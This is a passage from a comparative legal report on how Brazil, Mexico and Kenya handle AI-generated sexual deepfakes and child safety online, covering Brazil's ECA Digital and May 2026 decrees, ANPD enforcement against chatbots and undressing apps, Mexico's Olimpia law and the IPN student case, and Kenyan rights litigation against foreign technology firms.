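Brazilians call Law 15,211 of 2025 the ECA Digital, after the Portuguese initials of the Child and Adolescent Statute of 1990. The bill had been in Congress since 2022. In August 2025 a YouTuber known as Felca published a video about people who profit from sexualised content of children, and tens of millions watched it. Both chambers passed the bill before the end of the month. Lula signed it on 17 September and cut the transition period from a year to six months, so it took effect on 17 March 2026. The AI bill affects far more industries and has never had a similar surge of public attention.

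The law covers any digital product or service that targets children and teenagers or that they are likely to use, wherever its maker is based. Likely use depends on how attractive a service is to them, how easily they can access it and how much it endangers their privacy, safety or development. Under the law, digital products include internet applications, software, operating systems, app stores and connected games. A chatbot counts as an internet application. *Nem apps para adultos escapam* (Mozelli, 2026) reports that in October the ANPD published a guide to companies' obligations and that even apps for adults have to comply.

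A company that runs such a service has to:

- take reasonable steps, from the design stage onwards, to keep minors away from sexual abuse, pornography, bullying, encouragement of self-harm and other listed dangers;
- set privacy and safety options to their most protective level by default;
- check users' ages reliably if it offers material that is unsuitable for minors;
- remove material that violates children's rights once a victim, parent, prosecutor or children's rights group reports it, without waiting for a court order.

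The duty to act from the design stage is a duty of care. In the Grok case, the agencies relied on the 1990 statute and had to argue that X had given users the means to commit a crime. Under the new law they would only need to show that a company had done too little about a foreseeable risk.

Typing in a date of birth does not count as a reliable age check. The implementing decree, *Decreto Federal 12880* (2026), defines self-declaration as relying on information the user provides, with no further evidence that it is true. App stores and operating systems must estimate a user's age and pass an age signal to the apps on the device. In June the ANPD began checking how Apple, Google and Microsoft were doing this, according to TeleSíntese's *ECA Digital* (2026). If the signals work, a small chatbot company abroad would not need to build its own age check, and it could hardly claim it didn't know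 a user was 13.

The ANPD can issue warnings and fines of up to 10% of a group's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation. The data protection law has the same cap, so little has changed for the largest companies. The child-protection law is much tougher on companies with little or no Brazilian revenue, because it allows a fine of 10 to 1,000 reais per registered user instead. A foreign chatbot with two million registered users and no income in Brazil would face a fine of at least 20 million reais (about $3.6 million). A data protection fine would come to almost nothing, because it is a share of Brazilian revenue. Collecting the money from a company with no assets in the country would still be hard.

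Only a court can impose the law's heaviest penalties, temporary suspension of a service and a ban. A separate decree of September 2025 sets out which bodies carry out the court's blocking order. The ANPD can still stop part of a service with a preventive measure, as it tried to do with TikTok's feed in 2024. *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT* (Panho, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the ANPD had suspended live streams on Discord, a chat platform. That was probably a preventive measure too, since it stopped only one feature.

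### What the decrees require

Lula signed both decrees on 20 May 2026, and they took effect 60 days after publication. The first, *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (Diário Oficial da União, 2026), amends the rules that implement the 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil. It requires every provider of internet applications to keep an office and a legal representative in Brazil. The representative must be a company with the power to answer to courts and agencies, explain how the service works, obey court orders and pay fines. X Brasil told the authorities in January that it had no means to intervene in how X worked. Under the decree, X must have a representative that can at least give the authorities information and answer for penalties.

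Decree 12,975 also adopts the duty of care from the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling, which makes services that carry other people's content liable for a "systemic failure" to take down certain serious material. The decree's list includes terrorism, sexual crimes against children and crimes committed against women because of their sex. A systemic failure occurs when a company cannot prove that it took adequate measures, which must offer the highest level of security available for its type of service and prevent mass circulation. This burden of proof matters because the agencies spent much of 2026 asking X for evidence that its safeguards worked.

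The second decree concerns violence against women online. Diário Oficial da União's *Decreto nº 12.976, de 20 de maio de 2026* (2026) defines intimate content as images, video, audio or text that expose "nudity, semi-nudity, a sexual act or a sexualising context", including content that an AI system made or altered. This covers much more than fake nudes. An edit that puts a colleague in a bikini would probably count as semi-nudity or a sexualising context.

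Article 9 bars providers from generating or modifying intimate content of a third person with AI, or with any other technology that alters the victim's image or voice. The ban falls on the provider, so a company can't avoid it by arguing that the user was the author. Article 10 requires AI services to have safeguards that recognise and block requests for such content, in proportion to each service's traffic and level of risk, and leaves the details to the ANPD.

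The wording of the ban raises several questions:

- It doesn't mention consent. An adult performer might want AI-made pictures of herself, and a strict reading would forbid them. The word "victim" suggests a narrower meaning, and the ANPD asks companies specifically how they block content made without the person's consent.
- Text probably falls outside it. The definition of intimate content includes written messages, but the ban concerns technology that alters an image or a voice. A chatbot could therefore write a sexual story about a named teacher, though a site that hosted the story would have to remove it after a valid notice.
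- It applies to providers of internet applications. A developer that only publishes a model for others to download could argue that it runs no application. Someone who puts that model behind a website would be covered.
- The decree as a whole protects women, but the articles on intimate content refer only to a victim or a third person. A man could reasonably rely on them, and a company might contest it.

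Women can also have intimate content removed faster. A service must take it down within two hours of a notice from the victim or her representative, who can be a lawyer, the police, a prosecutor or a public defender. The service must remove the image everywhere on its platform and mark it digitally so that it can automatically block later uploads. India has the same two-hour limit, but its rules do not clearly require a search for copies after a victim's own complaint. A victim in Brazil still has to find the first copy and identify herself to the company.

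Not all of these rules fit a chatbot that has no social network attached:

| Rule | Who must follow it | Does it cover a stand-alone chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Office and legal representative in Brazil | All internet applications | Yes |
| Duty of care against mass circulation | Services that carry users' content | Probably not |
| Removal within two hours | Services that display users' intimate content | Only if it hosts or shares what users make |
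| Ban on making intimate content of others | All internet applications | Yes |
| Safeguards that block such requests | AI-based services | Yes, with details left to the ANPD |

The duty of care also exempts email, private messaging and closed video calls. If a boy uses a chatbot to make a nude image of a classmate and shares it in a private group chat, the duty does not require the messaging service to look for it. Of the rules in the decrees, only the ban on making the image could protect her before anyone sees it.

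### Finding the companies behind the apps

On 21 August the ANPD opened a monitoring process on AI tools that can make intimate images. It wrote to the companies behind seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Copilot, Claude, Perplexity and DeepSeek. Grok is also among the most widely used, but the ANPD (2026) left it out because it was already inspecting Grok separately. It also notified Apple and Google as owners of the two main app stores.

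The chatbots are easy to identify. The apps that exist mainly to undress people in photographs are not, because their makers may be tiny companies anywhere in the world. The ANPD planned to find them as follows:

1. Make a list. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, had studied deepfake apps with the Peruvian organisation Situada and sent its findings to the ANPD. The Justice Ministry supplied another list. Officials checked which apps Brazilians could still download and dropped those that were gone or lacked the relevant features.
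2. Ask the app stores. Apple and Google were to report how often people in Brazil had downloaded each app between April and July 2026. They were also to give the name, email and postal address of its maker and add any important apps the officials had missed.
3. Choose whom to pursue. Officials would rank the apps by downloads and select enough of them to cover at least 95% of the total.
4. Notify the makers. A company with a postal address in Brazil would get a letter with proof of delivery. One without would get an email. If both failed, the ANPD would publish a public notice, which allows a case to proceed even though the company has not been reached directly.
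5. Assess the answers. Companies had ten working days to reply, in Portuguese and through the ANPD's online system. Those that answered late or not at all could face the department that handles sanctions.

The plan concentrates on the most widely used apps and allows for makers who are hard to find. The ANPD asked the stores for makers' contact details and provided for notice by email or publication, which showed that it expected little from the new duty to have a representative in Brazil. That duty had been in force for a month, but the ANPD's notice lists Brazilian subsidiaries for only three of the seven chatbots and foreign companies for ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and DeepSeek.

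The 95% target covers only downloads of apps that the officials and the stores have already found. It misses tools that people open in a browser, which someone who loses an app can switch to in minutes. In July the Justice Ministry sent the ANPD and the Federal Police a list of 32 websites that make fake nudes from photographs (Lucca, 2026, *Ministério identifica 32 sites de IA que alteram fotos para gerar nudez*). Five weeks later it asked them to block 80 sites (Lopes, 2026, *Ministério da Justiça pede à PF e à ANPD bloqueio*).

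The questionnaire asks AI companies whether their product can create or alter intimate content of other people. Those that answer yes must name the features available in Brazil and describe how and when they will stop this, while those that answer no must describe their filters. The ANPD asks for "yes" or "no" where possible, with a short explanation. This makes the replies easy to compare, but also makes it easy for companies to present themselves favourably. In January, the ANPD's inspectors had tested Grok by uploading photographs and checking the output. The August plan does not provide for the same test on ChatGPT or Gemini, so the agency could again receive only self-declared evidence, as it had from X.

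The ANPD planned to finish by November 2026 and promised a technical note with the answers in tables. As of early December, it does not seem to have published any results.

### The app stores

Apple and Google have a larger role here than in any of the other countries' cases against Grok. Both have Brazilian subsidiaries and a lot of business in the country. The maker of an undressing app may have neither, but it usually needs the stores to reach its customers. A store can cut off that access by removing the app, which the ANPD cannot do by fining a company it has never located.

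Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, which brings together government, business, academics and civil society, had also recommended that the stores act. In its *Nota pública sobre exploração sexual por uso indevido de inteligência artificial generativa*, it expressed concern that stores were offering tools for creating sexual images without supervision. It urged AI image services, app stores and platforms to act proactively by strengthening their moderation policies and committing to ban services, practices and users that break the rules. These recommendations do not bind companies. In its letter to the stores, the ANPD asks whether they have rules for such apps, how often they audit the apps and what happens to those that break the rules.

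The legal basis for putting this duty on the stores is weaker than the reasoning behind it. The ANPD cites an article of Decree 12,975 that requires services to remove third parties' criminal content after receiving a notice. To apply it to a store, the agency has to treat an app as content. An app that exists only to make fake nudes may fit, but a photo editor with many lawful uses would not. The decree also forbids the ANPD to send notices about individual items of criminal content. If an app is content, a store could argue that the ANPD may examine its review system but may not demand the removal of a particular app. A victim or a prosecutor would have to send that notice.

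People who have already installed an app can keep using it after a store removes it, unless its maker also shuts down the servers that produce the images. Removal mainly protects people from new users, and only until the maker returns under another name.

### Which enforcement concerns AI

The ANPD's busiest months so far were mostly about social media:

| Date in 2026 | Target | Issue | About AI models? |
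|---|---|---|---|
| June | Apple, Google and Microsoft | Age checks in app stores and operating systems | No |
| By August | Discord | Live streams | No |
| August | TikTok | Children's personal data | No |
| From August | 11 platform companies, including X | Compliance with the decrees and the child statute | No |
| From August | Seven chatbots, two app stores and smaller apps | Intimate images of other people | Yes |
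| September | 13 AI companion apps | Risks to minors | Yes |
| November | AI services | Images of child sexual abuse | Yes |

The largest penalty was a fine of 153.7 million reais on TikTok. The ANPD calculated that TikTok may have collected the personal data of about 20% of Brazilian children in a single year (Andrade, 2026, *TikTok pode ter coletado dados de 20% das crianças brasileiras*). It imposed the fine under the 2018 data protection law, not the new child statute, so the case is not evidence that the 2026 rules work.

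The platform monitoring began on the same timetable as the AI monitoring. It covers Discord, Meta's networks, Kwai, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Reddit, Snapchat, Telegram, TikTok, X and YouTube, according to a separate ANPD plan. It examines how these services handle complaints, protect minors and stop criminal content from spreading. That content will include AI-generated pictures, but the monitoring does not examine the companies' models.

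The 13 companion apps on the government's list, including Character.AI and Replika, pose a different problem from undressing tools. They let users chat with an invented friend or lover. *Governo mira 13 apps de 'namorados de IA' por riscos a menores* (Franco, 2026) reports that an analysis found problems with age checks, sexualised content and data collection. The ban on intimate images would seldom apply, because the characters are usually fictional. The child statute fits much better, because it requires companies to design their products to prevent risks such as a sexual conversation with a 13-year-old. Companion apps may be the best test of whether a general law on children's safety can govern a chatbot's behaviour.

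In late November, the authorities checked safeguards against AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Reports of child sexual exploitation were rising at the time, according to Jornal de Brasília. The state's case is strongest on such images, because no company can claim that they have a lawful use. But the authorities do not yet seem to have fined any AI developer under the child statute or the decrees, or to have suspended a model.

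### The electoral court's rules

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, which runs elections and makes rules for them, had already regulated AI before the decrees. In 2024 it required campaigns to label synthetic content, banned deepfakes of candidates and barred chatbots that pretend to be a candidate talking to voters. For the general election of October 2026, it also prohibited new AI-made content showing candidates from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, and barred AI services from recommending candidates, even if a voter asks. The restriction on recommendations applies directly to models, because only the developer can change how a chatbot answers. During a campaign the court has more leverage than the ANPD, because it can order removals within hours and platforms know that it has a record of enforcing its orders. That may be why X Brasil filed its August compliance plan,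 which covered X and Grok. The rules apply only to elections, though, so they do not protect a woman whose picture has no connection with a campaign.

### Is a decree doing a statute's work?

Under Brazil's constitution, only a law can require or forbid people to do something. The president may issue decrees to carry out laws, but not to create new duties. Both decrees cite the Marco Civil as the law they carry out, but Congress passed it in 2014 and it contains nothing about generating images. A company could therefore argue that Lula used the decrees to impose duties that the Chamber of Deputies had not yet approved in the AI bill.

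The strength of this objection depends on the article of the decree. The two-hour limit has the best legal support, because the Marco Civil already requires services to remove intimate images after a notice from the person shown, and the decree mostly adds a deadline. The duty of care and the requirement to have a representative closely follow the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on article 19, which gives them a basis outside the decree. However, that ruling was still open to appeal in January, and the court had called on Congress to legislate.

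Article 9, the ban on making intimate images with AI, is the most open to challenge because it makes a substantial change without Congress. The penal code punishes the person who makes a montage placing someone in an intimate scene, while the decree places the duty on the company whose tool made it. The government could reply that the conduct is already unlawful, since the penal code punishes such montages and the data protection law restricts what companies may do with someone's photograph.

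Penalties are another weak point. The decree has the ANPD investigate breaches under three statutes: the Marco Civil, the data protection law and the child statute. The Marco Civil allows fines of up to 10% of Brazilian revenue, but only for breaches of its articles on personal data and private communications, which don't cover making an image. If the ANPD fined a developer only for breaking article 9 of the decree, the company would have a good case for getting the fine annulled. The agency would have a stronger case if it also showed that the model had misused a real woman's photograph, as its officials argued against Grok, or that the victim was a child. The penalty would then come from a statute, and the decree would describe what a careful company does.

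Congress can also suspend a decree that exceeds the president's powers, and a later government can repeal one without a vote. A company deciding whether to rebuild its filters for Brazil therefore has to consider whether the rule will last. The child-protection statute is much more likely to last, but it protects only minors.

### One agency with many powers

The ANPD now supervises personal data, children's safety online and the duties of platforms. It can write detailed rules, check compliance and impose fines in all three fields. Critics can reasonably worry that an agency with so many powers could pressure companies over lawful speech, especially because it is attached to the Justice Ministry.

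Brazil has some safeguards against this. According to an ANPD document, a February 2026 law turned the ANPD from a data protection authority into a regulatory agency with autonomy over its decisions, staff and budget, subject to the general rules for such agencies. Decree 12,975 forbids the agency to punish a company for keeping or removing a single post, and services must consider context, religious freedom, criticism and satire when they decide on a complaint. Allegations of defamation still need a court order, which makes it harder for politicians to use the system against their critics. Under the child statute, only a court can suspend a whole service. Brazil's arrangement is more careful than Indonesia's, where a ministry blocked Grok without going to a judge.

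In September, by contrast, the technology sector feared that the ANPD would lose influence, after a new Justice Ministry initiative suggested that several parts of the government were competing to write the rules for platforms, according to *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs* (Machado da Costa, 2026). A foreign developer may well find one regulator with clear rules easier to deal with than three agencies sending joint letters, as they did to X.

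The ANPD's lack of staff is probably a bigger problem for victims than the limits on its powers. Two officials drafted the note on AI tools with their coordinators, and one was on loan from another body while the other was temporary. The agency asked nine services for answers in the first phase alone, had a separate process open on 11 platform companies and still had the Grok inspection to finish. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself can send the service a notice and expect the image to be removed within two hours. If the service ignores her, she can sue or complain to the ANPD, which has not yet resolved most of its sanction cases.

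## Mexico: prosecuting users when the developer is abroad

Mexico's main law on fake nudes made with AI, the Olimpia law, punishes the person who makes or shares the picture. Brazil's decree of May 2026 instead bars companies from making fake nudes of other people with AI. Mexican prosecutors can use the Olimpia law without finding anyone abroad, but they still have to prove who made the picture, and a foreign company may hold the best evidence.

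### The Olimpia law

Olimpia Coral Melo, from the state of Puebla, complained to the authorities about an intimate video of her that had spread online, and learned that no offence covered this. In 2014 she proposed one to the state's congress, which adopted it in 2018. Other states followed, and a federal version appeared on 1 June 2021. UNAM's *Ley Olimpia* explains that the name "Ley Olimpia" refers to a set of reforms, not a single statute, and that penalties vary. Aguascalientes sets one to four years in prison, while the federal penal code sets three to six years and a fine.

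Two parts of the federal offence matter for sexualised deepfakes. Article 199 Octies punishes anyone who records, produces or shares sexual images, video or audio of an adult without consent. Article 199 Nonies extends the penalty to people who share material that does not match the person it supposedly shows. That wording fits a fake body with a real woman's face, though legislators may have been thinking of a man who posts a stranger's nude photograph under his former girlfriend's name. SEP's *Ley Olimpia* (2024), an education ministry leaflet, describes the offence as covering "real or altered" content.

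Someone who makes a fake but doesn't share it is harder to convict. Article 199 Nonies covers only sharing, so a prosecutor would have to use article 199 Octies, and the defence could argue that an invented body is not intimate content "of a person". In March 2025 a deputy from the governing party, Morena, argued in Milenio that federal law did not explicitly cover images manipulated to make people look naked. That overstates the gap, since article 199 Nonies already covers most people who circulate such images. In August 2025 a committee report in the gazette of the Cámara de Diputados (2025), the lower house, proposed adding AI to article 199 Octies and two articles on offences against minors.

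The 2021 reforms also let prosecutors and judges order platforms to block or delete images connected with an investigation. The platform must tell the user who posted the image that it is complying with a court order, and a judge must hold a hearing within five days to confirm, change or cancel the measure, according to the decree as published by the Supremo Tribunal de Justicia de Sonora. The order must identify the provider and the exact web address. An order could therefore make X delete a picture, but it would not make xAI change how Grok responds to later requests.

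Some states have gone further and named AI in their laws. Sinaloa's penal code sets three to six years in prison for using AI to manipulate a person's intimate sexual content without consent. It defines AI as programs that analyse photographs, audio or video and offer automatic adjustments to them, which would include an ordinary beauty filter. This broad definition does little harm because the offence still requires sexual content and a lack of consent. El Reportero de la Comunidad (2025) reported that the Supreme Court (SCJN) upheld the article on 20 February 2025 after the federal government challenged it.

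The court has been less tolerant of vague offences. In April 2026 it struck down Puebla's crime of "cyber-harassment" because the text did not make clear what it prohibited and officials might have used it against legitimate posts, according to SCJN's *Boletín mensual de Resoluciones del Pleno* (2026). States can therefore punish AI abuse if they define the conduct precisely. Neither the Sinaloa article nor the federal one requires makers of AI tools to build in safeguards.

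### The Polytechnic case

In October 2023, students at a business school of the National Polytechnic Institute (IPN) in Mexico City found sexual pictures of themselves on a classmate's iPad. They said he had photographed them without asking and used AI to remove their clothes, and that there were about 50,000 edited pictures, according to Generación Universitaria's *IPN expulsa a alumno que editaba fotos de compañeras con IA*. The press calls him Diego N because Mexican media usually withhold the surnames of accused people. The IPN expelled him, and police detained him that month.

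Eight women filed complaints, and prosecutors opened a separate investigation file for each. The iPad also held real intimate photographs of classmates, according to a commentary by Rodríguez Campos. Mexico City's penal code punishes making or sharing intimate sexual images without consent and expressly includes simulated images, so it covered the AI-generated pictures.

The first trial ended in December 2024 with an acquittal on two of the eight complaints. The complainants' lawyer, Valeria Martínez Mondragón, said the judge found the 166,900 photographs and 2,012 videos on the iPad insufficient proof, El Venezolano's *Absuelven a estudiante que alteró fotos de sus compañeras con IA* (2024) reported. The women planned to appeal, according to Mexico Business News' *Olimpia Law*.

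The size of a collection does not prove the offence against any one woman, however understandable the outrage at the ruling. For each complainant, the prosecution had to show that a particular picture depicted her, that she had not consented, and that the accused had made or shared it. A file on his iPad is strong evidence that he possessed it but weaker evidence that he created it. Because classmates had found the pictures and the school had taken charge of the iPad, the defence could also question how the evidence reached the police. Martínez represented the losing side, so her summary may leave out some of the judge's reasons.

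President Claudia Sheinbaum responded that using AI to sexualise a woman's image was a new form of violence and needed its own offence, El Cronista reported in *Claudia Sheinbaum quiere cambiar para siempre la justicia en México*. A new offence would probably not have changed the result, because Mexico City already punished simulated images and a prosecutor would still have had to prove who made them.

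Diego N remained in detention because prosecutors had brought a second case in March 2024. They accused him of human trafficking for storing photographs of minors in sexual acts, La Silla Rota's *Ley Olimpia* reported. Mexico's child pornography offences are in a 2012 law against trafficking, so he faced that charge although nobody accused him of moving anyone. A judge convicted him in May 2025 and sentenced him to five years, according to a student collective quoted in Ground News' *Sentenced to Five Years in Prison Diego N, a Former Student*.

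Under the 2012 law, storing such material without intending to sell or distribute it carries five to 15 years in prison, so his five-year sentence matches the minimum for possession. Possession was much easier to prove than authorship because the files were on the iPad.

| Date | Step | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Detention and expulsion | Classmates' complaints and the pictures on the iPad |
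| March 2024 | Second prosecution | Sexual images of minors on the device |
| December 2024 | Acquittal on two of eight complaints | Proof of the offence against each woman |
| May 2025 | Five-year sentence | Possession of images of minors |

Before the first trial, Día Día's *México, camino a la primera sentencia por violencia digital con IA* suggested that the case could produce the world's first sentence for digital violence using AI. The conviction that followed would have been possible even if AI had never existed. It also didn't address the complaints of the adults who had reported him for what he did to pictures of them. People had to request the judgments to read them, and one request led to a ruling by Info CDMX, Mexico City's transparency body.

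### Why the toolmaker stayed out of it

All four steps were directed at the student, and none required anything of the company whose software he had used to make fake nude images of his classmates. His conviction would not have stopped other customers from using the software in the same way.

That company might have supplied the missing evidence. If the program ran on a remote server, as most image generators do, the company's records could have shown which account uploaded a photograph, when, and from which internet address. A Mexican prosecutor can demand such records from a local firm, but would normally have to request them through the other country's authorities if the firm is foreign and has no Mexican office. That can take months, and the company behind a small app may not keep records.

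Charging the company would also have been difficult, although Mexico is less restrictive than Brazil on this point. Mexico's national code of criminal procedure makes companies liable for offences committed in their name, for their benefit or through means they provide, if they also failed to exercise proper control over their organisation. An undressing app could count as such means. But Mexico City's penal code limits this liability to offences by a company's own representatives or staff, and Diego N was a customer. A prosecutor would have to argue that the company's managers had produced the pictures, and then find a way to bring the company to court.

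A Mexican woman would have faced the same difficulty if a stranger had used Grok to undress her in a photo in January 2026, during the surge in such images that led three Southeast Asian governments to block the chatbot. The Olimpia law would have given her a good case against a user she could identify. But many of the accounts making these requests were anonymous, so she might first have needed X's help to find out who the user was.

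### The end of INAI

Data protection law is better suited to pursuing a company than the Olimpia law is, because it regulates whoever processes personal data. The National Institute for Transparency, Access to Information and Personal Data Protection (INAI), which was independent of the government, enforced it until 2025. A constitutional decree of 20 December 2024 abolished INAI and six other bodies, including the competition commission and the telecommunications regulator, and transferred their work to the government (Animal Político, 2024). The Ministry of Anti-Corruption and Good Governance took over INAI's functions.

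Congress then passed a new data protection law for companies as part of the same package (IDC Online, *Secretaría Anticorrupción y Buen Gobierno asumirá funciones del INAI*, 2025). The ministry changed its internal rules on 21 March 2025 and created a unit called Transparencia para el Pueblo ("Transparency for the People"), according to a legal notice from Universidad Iberoamericana (*Reglamento Transparencia para el Pueblo y modificaciones Secretaría Anticorrupción*, 2025). That October, a Supreme Court officer tried to deliver an order to INAI but had nobody to give it to, according to a court record (SCJN, 2025). The court had just closed a challenge that the institute had brought in 2019.

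Sheinbaum defended the change as an end to excessive spending and promised more transparency and no corruption, according to El Cronista's *El Gobierno respondió a las denuncias por falta de transparencia y corrupción*. Fundar (2026), a Mexican research and advocacy group, objects that responsibility for transparency has moved from INAI and 32 state bodies to more than 270 authorities, and that specialist knowledge has been lost. Its criticism mostly concerns citizens' access to government documents. For companies' use of personal data, the change replaced one federal authority with another.

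A regulator's independence also matters less in cases about a foreign chatbot than in cases about the state. A ministry has a conflict of interest if the police misuse someone's data, but it has no such reason to protect xAI. It could still go easy on an American company to help the president in trade talks with Washington, and an independent institute would have been better placed to resist that pressure.

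INAI's record against foreign technology companies was modest. In 2015 its predecessor began a case against Google México over search results about a businessman. Google México argued that its American parent ran the search engine. The authority rejected that defence, but a federal court set the decision aside in 2016 because a magazine whose article was at stake had not had a hearing. In May 2023 the Ibero-American network of data protection authorities, to which INAI belonged, announced coordinated action on ChatGPT.

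That sort of cooperation may be the most serious loss, because a country that cannot easily compel a foreign developer gains a lot from acting with others. INAI had chaired the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide association of data protection authorities. The assembly expects its members to have a degree of independence that a ministry will struggle to show.

The new law defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, so the ministry could argue, as the Brazilian inspectors did, that a fake nude is its victim's data. The law also lets people object to some automated decisions that significantly affect them. The ministry can impose fines of up to 320,000 times a daily reference unit, or about 37 million pesos (roughly $2 million), and can double the fine for sensitive data.

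But a victim normally has to write to the company first and give it 20 working days to answer. The ministry then has 50 more to decide, and can extend that once. The regulations under the old law covered a foreign company only if it used equipment in Mexico or if a contract or international law made Mexican law apply. A company whose chatbot runs on servers in Tennessee could dispute that Mexican law applies to it. The ministry also cannot order internet providers to block the chatbot.

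Since 2021, Mexico's tax authority has been able to have internet providers block foreign digital services that fail to register for value-added tax. Google is now contesting a 2026 tax provision that gives the authority access to information from digital services, according to the column *El gigante de las chicanas* (Richter, 2026). In June 2026, the Supreme Court also refused Google protection against the deadlines in Mexico's competition law, as *Corte niega amparo de Google contra plazos de ley antimonopolio* (Ortiz, 2026) reported. Mexico therefore has much stronger ways to press a foreign technology company over tax and competition than over an AI-generated image of a student.

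### What Profeco can do

Profeco, the federal consumer agency, mediates between customers and suppliers, inspects businesses, orders misleading advertisements off the air and imposes fines. It can also sue on behalf of a group of consumers. In December 2022, after Ticketmaster turned away people with valid tickets to a Bad Bunny concert in Mexico City, Profeco obtained full refunds plus 20%. Ticketmaster had a business in Mexico to protect, and a chatbot company with paying Mexican subscribers might too.

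Most victims of sexualised deepfakes would have trouble using the agency, because Mexican law, unlike Brazil's, defines a consumer only as the person who acquires or enjoys a product or service as its final recipient. That definition covers a man who pays for an undressing app but not the woman in the picture.

Profeco would have a stronger legal basis for acting on claims from users themselves, such as that a chatbot's maker had lied about its safety for teenagers or kept charging for subscriptions after they were cancelled. It could also treat an app's advertising as misleading. Profeco has published an explainer on the Olimpia law, which addresses digital sexual violence. UAM's *La Ley Olimpia y la pornografía digital* cites that explainer.

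### Richter v Google

A victim who doesn't want to depend on an agency can sue, but the case may take years. Ulrich Richter Morales, a Mexico City lawyer, has spent about a decade in litigation.

In March 2014 an anonymous blog on Blogger, Google's blogging service, accused Richter of money laundering and drug trafficking. ECIJA's *Google adds one more legal battle in Mexico* (2022) reports that the blog used altered photographs. Richter asked Google to take it down. Google refused, citing free expression and its own policies, so he and Claudia Ramírez Tavera sued both the American company and its Mexican subsidiary.

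Richter first had to establish that a Mexican court could hear the case. Google contested this, lost before a federal judge and appealed to the Supreme Court, then withdrew the appeal. Masterhacks' *Abogado mexicano gana «round» en demanda contra Google* quotes the court as saying that it could therefore no longer rule on the substance. Richter won on jurisdiction, but other claimants did not get a Supreme Court precedent.

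In March 2021 a Mexico City court held Google responsible for the blog and awarded Richter about 1.6 billion pesos in moral damages, which compensate for harm to feelings and reputation. An appeal court raised the award in June 2022 to about 5 billion pesos (roughly $260 million). Google called the ruling "arbitrary, excessive and without any basis", NDTV reported. The blog was still online at that point, according to Mexico News Daily's *Google ordered to pay 4 billion pesos for 2015 defamation of lawyer*.

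The Supreme Court took the case in May 2023, according to Riviera Maya News' *5 Billion Lawsuit Against Google Reaches Supreme Court*. In April 2026, Project DISCO's *Why a Pending Court Case in Mexico Could Undermine a Key Achievement* (2026) expected a ruling within weeks. The court had probably not ruled by late June, when Richter attacked Google in a column over several other court cases but did not mention a ruling in this one. In September, El Imparcial's *Meta y Google enfrentan juicios en México por derechos humanos* (2026) noted that pending cases against Meta and Google could set the criteria for later disputes between users and platforms.

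Project DISCO, run by an American technology industry association, argues that upholding the award would breach the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. Article 19.17 of that agreement protects online services from liability for what others post. One weakness in this argument, which Project DISCO does not mention, is that the article did not apply to Mexico until July 2023, after both awards. Its warning about speech is more persuasive. A service that could owe $260 million over one blog would delete almost anything a rich person complained about. The Internet Society and Wikimedia made the same argument to the Mexican court.

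A Google victory might protect an AI developer less than it protects Google, because Article 19.17 does not cover a service that created or developed the material, even in part. The article also does not affect criminal law. Google only hosted the blog, whereas Grok generated the pictures. If the court upholds the award against Google, a company that makes the harmful image itself would be in an even worse position.

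Richter is a lawyer with his own firm, and the company he sued had a subsidiary and a large advertising business in Mexico. Even so, he had to start another legal fight, over a trademark licence dated 2005 that he says Google and Google México faked. He accuses Google of using delaying tactics for more than eight months to prevent a judgment on it. He is not a neutral witness, but such a licence matters to anyone suing a foreign group because it helps to present the local company as a separate business that merely uses the brand. A student who was the victim of a fake nude and had no money would be unlikely to get that far.

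The Supreme Court has been more willing to hold a company liable for enabling a stranger's abuse when the company was local. In April 2026 it ruled against a mobile phone operator that had given an impostor a replacement for a customer's SIM card without properly checking their identity. The impostor took over her line and gained access to her bank details, accounts and intimate photographs. The court rejected the operator's argument that she was to blame for storing such photographs, ordered a lower court to recalculate her compensation and listed the identity checks that operators must carry out, according to the SCJN bulletin.

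A lawyer could build on that reasoning against an image generator, since in both cases a company failed to take an obvious precaution and a third party did the harm. The operator, however, had a Mexican licence, Mexican bank accounts and a contract with the victim. A woman who has never used the foreign chatbot that made a fake nude of her would first have to persuade a judge to extend the duty to her, and would then have to collect the money from a company abroad.

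## Kenya: suing foreign technology companies in local courts

Kenya's 2010 constitution gives victims a legal route that Mexican law lacks, because its Bill of Rights binds private companies as well as the state. Kenyans and other Africans have used it to sue Meta and the company behind World, a project that scans people's irises. None of these cases is about a chatbot, and nobody seems to have sued a developer in Kenya over a chatbot's output. But the claimants have had to answer the objection such a developer would raise first, that Kenyan courts have no jurisdiction over foreign companies.

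### Who can bring a rights claim

Article 22 of Kenya's 2010 constitution lets anyone go to court over a violation of the Bill of Rights, including on behalf of other people or in the public interest. Article 258 does the same for other breaches of the constitution. Before 2010, courts generally heard only people directly affected by the conduct. In the World case, *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court explained the current rules on who can sue. Article 20 extends the Bill of Rights to private persons, and article 23 lets the court award damages, issue injunctions and quash a company's decisions.

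A group with lawyers can therefore sue for people who can't afford to, or who don't know that a company holds their data. Claimants don't need a contract with the company, so a woman shown in a fake nude image could rely on her right to privacy even if she had never used the chatbot.

Courts usually expect people to try other remedies before suing. World's companies argued that Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional litigation group, should have complained to the data protection commissioner first. Aburili disagreed, because the Data Protection Act, 2019 allows complaints only from "data subjects", the people the data describes. A woman shown in a fake nude is a data subject, so a developer could raise this objection against her with more success. Judges can make exceptions for cases that raise new constitutional questions, and hers might well qualify.

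### How a court decides that it can hear the case

The claimant first has to notify the company. Kenya's civil procedure rules require the court's permission to deliver legal papers abroad, but a claimant can serve a local agent who does business for the company. World's companies had agents in Nairobi who ran the scanning. A Nairobi law firm argued their case but did not object to how they had received the papers until the final submissions, and Aburili held that by then they had lost the right to object. She added that courts should not cling to old methods of service when email is faster and often more secure.

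A company that objects at the start, as Meta did, can still argue that the dispute has too little to do with Kenya. Claimants reply by pointing to staff, contractors, customers or harm in the country. In Meta's employment cases, the judges treated these as disputed facts for a trial, so the claims could proceed, but Meta can make the same argument again then.

### The content moderators against Meta and Sama

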